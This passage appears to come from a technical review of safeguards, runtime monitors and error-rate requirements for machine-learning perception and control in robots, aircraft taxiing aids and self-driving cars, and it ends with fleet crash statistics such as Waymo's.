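Even so, the targeted trials revealed a problem that the random ones had hidden, which supports testing difficult conditions separately. Imrie and colleagues advise the team to revise its training and test plans. They also suggest a safeguard for faults that appear once the model is in the vehicle, which would replace the model's action with a predefined safe one. The vehicle's safety would then depend more on whether the safeguard activates at the right time and less on what the model has learned.

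## The case for conventional safeguards around the AI

Some engineers would rely on a simple safeguard around the AI, rather than on the AI itself, for everything that matters for safety. The safeguard limits what the machine can do, and engineers verify it by established methods. Because the AI works within those limits, it needs few safety requirements of its own.

This approach is most useful against failures that nobody foresaw. A light barrier stops the robot arm even if the camera model missed someone for a reason its developers did not think to test. The approach also makes updates easier, because the developer can retrain the model that plans the arm's movements and the evidence that the barrier works still holds, as long as the arm's reach, speed and load have not changed.

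That evidence can be far stronger than anything available for a trained model. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design with two contactors, heavy switches that cut power to the motors. The calculated rate for the pair is 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 79,000 years of continuous running. The figure covers only hardware faults, so it does not show that the barrier is in the right place.

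### Safeguards in a robot cell

Industrial robots have worked this way for decades. ISO (2025) sets the requirements in ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot applications in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The 2025 edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for people and robots that share a workspace. The main safeguards are:

- fences and other guards, which keep people out of the robot's reach
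- protective stops, which halt the robot when a device such as a light barrier detects someone
- speed monitoring, which checks that the robot stays below a set limit
- power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure
- speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as a person approaches.

Conventional safeguards such as force limiting and laser scanners don't need a trained model. Power and force limiting lets a robot work without a fence, but it can make the robot very slow. IBF Solutions explains that the limits differ between a body part that the robot traps and one that it only pushes aside. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured collision forces for a robot that tightens screws on an engine block. They arrived at speed limits of 0.05 metres per second for contact with the head and 0.2 for the thighs,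 compared with the robot's full speed of 1.6. The job took 35 seconds when the robot kept to the lowest limit throughout, and 27 seconds with a laser scanner that let it speed up when nobody was near.

### Working out the separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a calculation of how close a person can come before the robot must start to stop:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + A

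Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's. The system takes t_r seconds to react, and the robot then takes t_s seconds and d_s metres to stop. The term A allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the standards assume, while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. A laser scanner and its controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances come to 0.2 metres. An engineer then replaces the scanner with an AI detector that takes 0.2 seconds longer to react.

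| Part of the distance | Laser scanner | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

If the cell has no room for the extra half metre, the robot must slow down. With the same braking force, it could move no faster than 0.48 metres per second if the distance is to stay at 1.09 metres.

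The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are right. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), for instance, assumes a person moves at 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. In the example above, that speed would cut the scanner's distance to 0.77 metres, which is too short for someone who walks in at normal speed. But an inspector can see the assumption and dispute it, which is much harder with something a network has learned.

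### When the AI becomes part of the safeguard

With the AI detector in place, the AI is part of the safety function. Its longest delay, its position errors and its rate of missed people must now meet safety requirements. The rate of missed people is included because the formula assumes that the system detects the person.

Bricher and Müller tested four AI methods of finding people in camera images. The longest delays ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, long enough for a person to walk 0.49 to 1.30 metres. Errors in measured depth ranged from about 15 to 40 centimetres, and one method did not detect the person in some poses. With the best method, the robot still finished its job in 23 seconds, four seconds sooner than with the laser scanner. That method was the slowest to react, but it located individual body parts more precisely than most of the others. The test involved one person and one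 task, and Bricher and Müller do not present the system as certified or ready for use.

Better hardware can reduce the delay. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports that a detector on a small dedicated chip takes about 25 milliseconds on average to process an image. In the example, an extra 25 milliseconds would add only 6.5 centimetres. Preventing the detector from missing people is harder than reducing the delay.

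*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot designed to avoid every place where a person might soon be. A model predicts the position of each of the person's joints over the next 0.4 seconds. The researchers measured the model's errors on recordings it had not trained on, and drew a sphere around each predicted joint large enough to contain the true position 99.99% of the time. The robot moves only if it can stop before it touches a sphere.

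Calculations from simulated placements of a person around the robot put the rate of dangerous failures at no more than 9.5 per ten million hours, with 99.999% confidence. This is just inside the range for performance level d, which collaborative robots commonly need. When the calculation used the model's own uncertainty estimates instead, the upper limit rose to about one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

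Thumm and colleagues call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for level d, because the system has no backup hardware. The figure is also based on a single person being in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would be enough to exceed the limit.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

A light barrier can only stop a machine, but some machines need another controller to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a trained model, normally runs the machine. A simple controller can return the machine to a safe condition, and a monitor determines when to switch between the two.

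The simple, verified controller does not have to do the job well. It can overrule the trained model even if the model is the better driver. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. For a pendulum that a motor keeps upright, Nesti and colleagues calculated the range of positions and speeds from which the simple controller could still keep it from falling. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a cautious estimate of this range makes the monitor intervene early, which leaves the AI less room to act. Frequent switching back and forth can itself make a machine unstable. In Nesti and colleagues'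 tests on the pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures that the trained controller would have caused.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a simulated car driven by an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The safety layer used no AI. It found obstacles with a geometric calculation on data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and braked if the model had missed one.

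The team made the model ignore an obstacle parked in the car's lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and never crashed with it. With the layer, the car never finished its route either, but the test ended each run as soon as the car stopped.

The layer also braked unnecessarily for an obstacle in the next lane. The car could drive past once the layer used the model's lane detection to judge which obstacles were in the car's path. Safety standards normally forbid a safeguard from relying on AI output that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues argue that this use is acceptable because the model detects lanes and obstacles separately. Their guarantee still holds if the model misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right. If it gets both wrong, the revised layer might ignore an obstacle that the original would have braked for.

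### Rules around a driving model

A less drastic safeguard leaves the model in control and corrects only its unsafe commands. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), traffic-safety rules check each command and replace an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. Critical collisions fell by up to 53%, with no loss in the overall driving score. However, the rules get their information about the scene from the model, so they cannot make the vehicle brake for a pedestrian the model has not detected.

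Other tests found fewer accidents, but less conclusively. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) added checks and a new decision layer to an end-to-end model. Incidents occurred in 48 of 3,625 simulated scenes, down from 103, but collisions that were the car's fault fell only from 11 to 8, which could be chance. *GuardAD* (2026) tested a logic-based guard on a driving model that processes images and language. In each trial, a pedestrian rushed into the car's lane. The model crashed in 13 of 20 trials without the guard and 8 of 20 with it, while an experienced human driver crashed in 7. Twenty trials are too few to tell how much the guard helped.

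Carmakers are starting to sell a more thorough version, with two complete sets of driving software. NVIDIA, which supplies both sets for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, says an end-to-end AI system does most of the driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds limits and backup. The companies planned to launch the system in the US by the end of 2026 as driver assistance, so a person must still supervise. A new S-Class intended for robotaxi services will also run both kinds of software side by side, according to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*.

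NVIDIA's announcement for the CLA mentions a five-star European crash-safety rating, to which the car's collision-avoidance features contributed. That rating covers the whole car, so it does not show how often the classical software corrects the AI or brakes unnecessarily. The announcement also does not describe how the classical software perceives the road. If it uses a trained model to detect pedestrians, it could miss the same ones as the AI it is supposed to check.

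### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Some safeguards check the model's inputs instead of the machine's movements. An out-of-distribution monitor compares each new input with the data the model learned from and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Hodge and colleagues list possible causes of such a difference, such as a blurred camera, a model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, or fog thicker than the designers expected. Someone must decide in advance what the machine does when the alarm sounds.

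Thumm and colleagues built two such monitors into their robot system and measured how well each could tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the image monitor scored 0.998 and the motion monitor 0.986. However, the tests were easy, because the unfamiliar images were pictures of tigers and the unfamiliar movements were human movements with the frames in the wrong order.

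The monitors did far worse at detecting the model's prediction failures, which is the task that matters for safety. When the team removed the inputs that the monitors had flagged, only 2 of the 436 failures disappeared. Most failures evidently happened on inputs that looked normal. Hodge and colleagues give an example of the same kind of failure, in which a model never learned one particular traffic sign even though its training data included it.

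The monitors also used about 45 of the system's 66 milliseconds of processing time. In the separation example, that time would add 12 centimetres to the distance. In a test of the full system, the system accepted only three-quarters of its new motion predictions and used older ones in place of the rest.

A monitor can also take the surroundings into account. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for a car that parks itself. It combines the object detector's uncertainty with conditions such as rain, light and speed to estimate how far the detector can be trusted. They also used software to learn the limits of safe operation from simulations. One resulting rule, for driving fast in heavy rain, appears to let the car continue when visibility is below 2.6 kilometres but not when it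 is better. An engineer can spot and reject a mistake like this in a written rule, but it would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

These monitors are useful as an extra layer, and their alarms can show developers which data to collect next. On present evidence, they are too weak to be the main safeguard.

### Machines without a simple safe state

A conventional safeguard needs a safe state that the machine can reach in time, and a way to trigger that state without relying on AI. A caged robot arm has both, because it is safe when still and unpowered, and a switch on the cage door can cut the power.

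A car on a motorway may have neither. If it stops in its lane, the car behind may hit it. The hard shoulder would be safer, but to get there the car has to find the shoulder and a gap in the traffic, and cars generally use trained models for that.

Bansal and colleagues' lidar layer shows how much a verified safeguard would have to restrict such a car. The layer is guaranteed to detect an object only if the object is tall enough for its distance, so the car must drive slowly enough to stop within the range where the guarantee holds. If that range were 50 metres, the stopping-distance formula from the stop-sign example would limit the car to just under 30 miles per hour on a wet road. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are still or moving away, so it does not cover a car that cuts in or a child who runs into the road.

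The same problem is beginning to appear in robots. Ding and colleagues at Siemens put a light barrier and an emergency stop around a two-legged robot that carries small objects between workstations. Both devices can meet the highest performance level, but they cannot simply cut the power, because the robot would fall over. It has to keep its balance while it stops, and the software that balances it has no established failure rate.

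Stopping also takes longer. The light barrier reacts in 11 milliseconds, but the robot needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to reach a stable stand, with the longest times when it has one foot in the air. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. The longest wireless delay their system allows would raise that to nearly 1.3 seconds, long enough for a person to walk two metres. When they deliberately interrupted communication with the robot, it came to a stable stand in all 12 trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have more than a one-in-four chance of passing all 12.

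### The cost of caution

Even where a safe state exists, safeguards can make a machine less useful. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German robot integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary stops to cautious assumptions in ordinary separation monitoring, such as that a person always walks at the same speed. If workers respond by switching the safeguard off, their only protection is the AI, which nobody was supposed to rely on.

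One reply is to use AI to improve the safeguard without making it part of the safeguard. Bajrami and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, installed a camera in two working robot cells and recorded where people walked over several shifts. Software then calculated how many stops each possible size of the scanner's protective zone would have caused. Passers-by often set off a large zone, and shrinking it reduces the stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking. In the separation example, halving the robot's speed would reduce the distance from 1.09 to 0.69 metres.

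For one of the cells, the software recommended cutting the zone from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The camera never controls the robot, and a safety engineer has to approve any change. If the AI miscounts the passers-by, the recommended zone may be inefficient, but the separation formula still determines how fast the robot may move within it. The companies allowed the trial only because of these safeguards. Confidentiality agreements prevent the team from publishing all the data, and the team found no other companies willing to take part. The two participating companies were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed inspection.

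Another option is to let AI make the first decision and keep a conventional safeguard behind it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaces laser scanners with a trained model that slows or stops the robot, but the robot also has a built-in function that stops it after a collision. If the model misses a person, the robot might bump them, so this works only if the robot is slow and light enough that the bump does no harm.

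For vehicles, the usual reply is to use them only where stopping is safe. A delivery robot at walking pace or a truck in a fenced yard can brake whenever its lidar detects something, and a false alarm does little harm. A car on a motorway cannot do this, so its maker can either give up motorway driving or accept that some of the software that keeps the car safe will be a trained model with its own safety requirements.

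## Can a safety target for the system be turned into a number for the AI?

Anyone who sets safety requirements for a trained model has to decide how often it may be wrong. Hawkins's stop-sign example gives a detection rate of 95% but leaves out the calculation behind it. Engineers who would judge only the whole vehicle doubt that such a calculation can be trusted. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, has published one for an aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). The calculation starts from the safety target and ends with an error rate for single images.

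### From missed signs to missed images

The system is a braking aid for aircraft on the ground. A trained model detects no-entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft is approaching one. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. Pilots still have to look out for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

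The safety assessment assigns part of this allowance, 4 in 10,000 per flight, to missed signs. Pai halves that share because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight. The AI component may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations, which is in effect a limit for each sign.

The component collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the model has detected it in at least six of them, in any order. If the model misses the sign in seven or more, the crew gets no warning. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and then needs another 20 metres to brake. The model has to start detecting the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the images.

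Suppose the model misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The binomial formula then gives the probability that the component fails:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here i is the number of missed images, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. If p is 0.1, the component fails for about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The failure rate reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1.

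A model that misses one image in ten can still meet a safety target 500 times stricter than its own error rate if the rest of the system allows 12 attempts and requires only six to succeed.

The figure of 0.1 is specific to this design. Under the same formula, the model could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if the component needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

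If the target were made 2,000 times stricter, at one missed sign in ten million, the model would only have to be three times better. The formula would still allow it to miss about 4% of images. This result depends entirely on the assumption that misses are independent of one another.

### How many test images?

Testers can only estimate a model's true miss rate from a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to find how large the sample must be:

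n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured rate and the true one, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at one in 1,000. With these values, the model must be tested on 26,393 images. If it misses exactly 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. At a miss rate of 0.112, the binomial formula gives a failure rate of about half the limit.

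Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution of errors, so it requires more data than necessary. With the normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, about 6,800 images would be enough. Both methods require images that are independent of one another and represent the conditions the aircraft will meet.

The second condition greatly increases the testing needed. Testers could get 26,393 images from about 2,200 approaches to signs by using all 12 images from each approach, but those images would not be independent. If they took one image from each approach, they would need 26,393 approaches. With about 34,500 approaches and no failures, they could show directly, with 99.9% confidence, that the whole component meets its target, without using the binomial formula.

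### When misses come in groups

Suppose fog or damage makes the model miss one sign in 1,000 in every image of that sign, while it handles all other signs as before. The component then fails for about one sign in 1,000, five times the limit. The average miss rate per image rises only from 0.1 to 0.101, which is far too small a change for a test with a tolerance of 0.012 to detect.

Other patterns do even more damage with the same average:

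| Pattern of misses | Average miss rate per image | Signs not confirmed, per 100,000 | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 5 | A quarter |
| After a miss, the model misses the next image 20% of the time | 0.1 | 44 | 2 times |
| One sign in 1,000 missed in every image, the rest as in the first row | 0.101 | 105 | 5 times |
| After a miss, the model misses the next image 50% of the time | 0.1 | 1,080 | 54 times |
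| One sign in ten missed in every image, the rest never | 0.1 | 10,000 | 500 times |

The average miss rate can also make a component look less safe than it is. A model that missed exactly six of every 12 images would have a miss rate of 0.5, but the component would never fail.

An engineer who didn't know how the misses cluster could guarantee the target only with a miss rate *p* of about 0.00012, roughly a thousand times stricter than Pai's 0.124. A failure takes at least seven misses, and 12 images contain 12*p* misses on average, so the failure rate cannot exceed 12*p*/7. The right miss rate lies between 0.00012 and 0.124, depending on how the misses cluster.

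The assumption matters even more where a single detection is enough. In the earlier robot example, the camera model has about seven frames in which to notice someone walking towards the arm. If it misses 10% of frames independently, it misses the person in all seven only once in ten million approaches. But if one person in 1,000 is pushing a trolley that hides their legs, and the model misses them in every frame, the rate of missed approaches is one in 1,000.

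### Pai's defence

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, since they come from one camera filming one scene and the model always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai still defends assuming independence, arguing first that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" because they were derived from it, and that random misses lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Pai's second argument is that the assumption serves only to write the requirements. Testers must verify them using realistic sequences of images that are not independent.

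The second part is sound. One of the requirements is the limit of 2 in 10,000 itself, so a component that missed every damaged sign should fail a large enough test. The first part does not work, because the derivation guarantees the target only if misses are independent. Real misses, like independent ones, lie between the best and worst cases, but they may be much closer to the worst. A miss rate of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable goal for developers, but achieving it does not show that a model meets the safety target.

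### Evidence from driving data

Studies of road scenes suggest that misses cluster strongly, although most of the evidence is indirect. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) compared a person detector's output with the recorded paths of people in video. Even with low-confidence detections accepted, 18% of the people were never detected in any frame. At a stricter setting, 55% were never detected. If misses were independent from frame to frame, they could hardly produce such figures among people who stay in view for more than a few frames. The detector is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

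The conditions that cause a detector to miss a pedestrian often last longer than one frame. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors and found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for the head. The detectors also missed people more often when they stood with their legs together. Someone waiting behind a parked car may have their lower body hidden and their legs together for many seconds.

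*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car that a lidar detector missed for three time steps in a row, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Tracking software that treated the misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, would have cut the estimated probability that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%. When the software allowed for persistent misses, the estimate was still 87.5%. Allowing for persistent misses improved tracking with all three detectors tested, which would be unlikely if misses were independent.

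Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, assume as a rule of thumb that successive frames are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and largely uncorrelated after ten metres. Pai's 12 images span about 19 metres, so by the ten-metre figure they count as only two separate views of the sign. If the model failed completely on one view in ten, it would miss both views for one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. The rule is only a guess, but it gives nearly the same result as the fourth row of the table.

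In a simulation of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated the car ahead disappearing from the system's view for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

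### The same method for a car

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar calculation for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour. The car's tracking software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. By the paper's analysis, braking must then stop for at least five more frames to cause a crash, so a crash takes at least 14 misses out of no more than 55 frames in the approach.

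A lidar detector tested on a public driving dataset missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raised these figures to 6.7% and 11.0%. By the binomial formula, 14 or more misses would then occur in at most about one in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of that figure. The detector's measured miss rate was no higher there, but 67 frames are too few to show that the true rate is low.

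Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres, so their upper limit is about one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The real rate could be much lower because they made cautious assumptions, for example that 14 misses always cause a crash. They wanted to demonstrate the method, which lets a developer trace each part of the risk to a measurement and see where more data would help most.

Salay and colleagues admit that independence fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once is likely to keep missing it. They suggest a separate formula for these cars, but a developer would need to know how common they are to use it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were strange enough for the detector to miss it throughout, the limit would be 11 times higher.

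### Backup sensors that fail together

A carmaker could add a second detector so that each covers for the other. If two detectors each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues show that both fail together with a probability of approximately:

ρ × p + p²

If two detectors each miss one object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. With a correlation of 0.01 between their errors, that rate is 11 times as high. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss about 600 objects in a million, so the second detector removes less than half of the failures.

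Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. Training the two networks on different data reduced the correlation somewhat, but giving them different designs barely changed it. They also calculated that proving a correlation is low enough to ignore would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy can make a car safer, but it does not greatly reduce the data its maker needs to prove a very low failure rate.

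Errors are less correlated between different kinds of sensor than between two networks looking at the same image. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same driving scenes. Within ten metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same object 2.9% of the time, but both missed it 5.2% of the time. The correlation is about 0.16, which is much lower than in the letter-reading test but still far too high to ignore. The miss rates include objects that were detected but located inaccurately.

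Some conditions affect both sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar, and that safety violations then become much more frequent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also covers software faults, such as a frozen image, that corrupt or delay data before the system combines it. In Pai's system, a frozen image would make all 12 looks at a sign identical, so they would count as only one.

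### Averages over different conditions

Pai's test-set calculation requires images that represent real use. Even a representative set can mislead if testers report only the average. Suppose the model misses 8% of images in clear weather and 40% in fog, and 5% of approaches are in fog. The average miss rate is 9.6%, which meets the requirement. But even if misses are independent, the component fails for about 16% of signs in fog and about eight signs in 1,000 overall, which is 40 times the limit.

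If the airport has a foggier winter than the testers expected, with fog on 20% of approaches, the failure rate rises to about 3%, even though the model and its results in each kind of weather are unchanged.

Separate requirements for each condition would deal with this problem, as long as the developers know which conditions matter. For example, the parking monitor by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divides fog into five bands by visibility, with visibility below 60 metres in the thickest band. In fog that thick, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots would have to slow down however much Pai's model improved, because at that speed the crew needs a warning at least 66 metres before the sign, which is farther than the visibility.

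### Counting the misses that matter

Pai's model only has to detect one kind of object, at distances where every miss matters, whereas a car's detector has to find many kinds, and Kaul and colleagues found that most of its misses are harmless.

An overall miss rate combines near and distant objects. In Cao and colleagues' data, both detectors missed 31.2% of all objects, but 5.2% of those within ten metres and 58.3% of those beyond 50 metres. A developer could greatly improve the overall rate by detecting more of the distant objects, without making the car any safer at low speed.

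Salay and colleagues therefore count only misses that could contribute to a particular accident. For the stopped vehicle, they count a missed car directly ahead but not one in a side street. Salvi and colleagues reuse this method and count only cars that the detector misses inside a marked region of the image. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) go further and train the model on scores for how safely the whole vehicle behaves. In simulation, vehicles with these models were safer than those with conventionally trained models.

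Such measures relate more closely to the safety target, but their results apply to only one vehicle. A miss at 40 metres may be harmless for a delivery robot and fatal for a car on a main road, so a supplier that sells the same detector for both would need two sets of results. These measures also don't account for clustering, because they still count dangerous misses one frame at a time.

### What would settle the question

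A small experiment could test whether misses are even roughly independent for a given machine. Testers would record 1,000 complete approaches to signs and count the misses in each. If misses were independent at a rate of 0.1, the chance of seeing even one approach with seven or more misses would be only 5%. If half of all misses led straight to another, there would be about 11 such approaches. The test could refute independence but not confirm it, because the model may miss some signs every time, and 1,000 approaches might easily include none of them.

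To show with 95% confidence that the component meets Pai's target, testers would need 15,000 approaches without a failure. A component that failed for 5 signs in 100,000 would meet the target but have slightly less than an even chance of passing this test, so testers should plan for more approaches and allow for a few failures. They would also need many different signs, because they can't learn how the component handles a damaged sign from thousands of passes by the same clean one.

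This kind of result would give the AI component a number, but the number would apply to a whole encounter with a sign instead of a single image. The airport target is lenient enough for testers to check directly whether a system meets it. Checking the limit of one late detection in ten million from the earlier stop-sign example would take 30 million approaches, so developers of such systems have to calculate at least part of the answer.

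Better calculations would include clustering. *PEM* (2023) fits a model to real driving data in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it in the previous frame, how far away it is and how much of it is visible. Engineers can then feed realistic runs of errors into a simulated car. But the recordings had labels for only two frames per second, too few to show what happens within Pai's 1.2 seconds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to calculate statistical confidence when one test result may depend on the last, and finds that consecutive failures strongly affect that confidence.

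The decisive study would use such a model to predict how often a component fails over whole encounters, then compare the prediction with recordings not used to build the model. It would need to cover several machines and failure rates that testers can measure, such as one in 1,000 or 10,000 encounters. If the predictions held at those rates, engineers would have some reason to trust them for rarer failures, although a cause too rare to appear in the recordings could still make them wrong. If the predictions failed even at one in 1,000, a per-image score would still be useful for comparing models but would not be enough to support a safety case.

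## What operating records and accident investigations show

A regulator could count the accidents that machines have in operation instead of calculating how often a trained model may be wrong. If a fleet of self-driving cars crashes rarely enough, supporters of whole-vehicle rules can argue that the law need not cover how many stop signs the camera model misses. That argument holds only if the cars have driven enough to show that crashes are rare, and if the crash counts include the failures that matter.

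### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal-crash rate of human drivers in the US at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it matches a human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. A single fatal crash, regardless of who caused it, raises that distance to 395 million miles.

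The miles also have to be relevant to the software now on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, widely deployed a software release in mid-September 2025 and began to replace it on 5 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so the release covered roughly 15 million miles. Even with no fatal crash, that distance could show only that the rate was below 20 per 100 million miles, a limit about 17 times the human figure.

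A new software release keeps much of the old code, so miles driven on earlier releases are still some evidence of its safety, but how much depends on what changed. The autumn 2025 release made the cars drive past stopped school buses, although the system had already covered more than 100 million miles.

### Waymo's own figures

The largest published record, on Waymo's safety page, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

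By this comparison, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. They were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

The table shows crashes with any injury. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts using the exact Poisson method, a standard way of allowing for chance in small counts. The calculation leaves out uncertainty in the human rates, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

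| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
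| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Waymo compares its cars with average drivers because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety. The draft UN rules set the stricter standard of a competent and careful driver, and Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel. Its crash rates therefore cannot show whether its cars meet the UN standard.

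Waymo also pools data from all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. If one release were worse than the rest, the average might not show it.

### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by researchers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. They read the descriptions of crashes that companies must send to NHTSA and excluded those they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. This removed 78% of the crashes in their sample, many of them scrapes.

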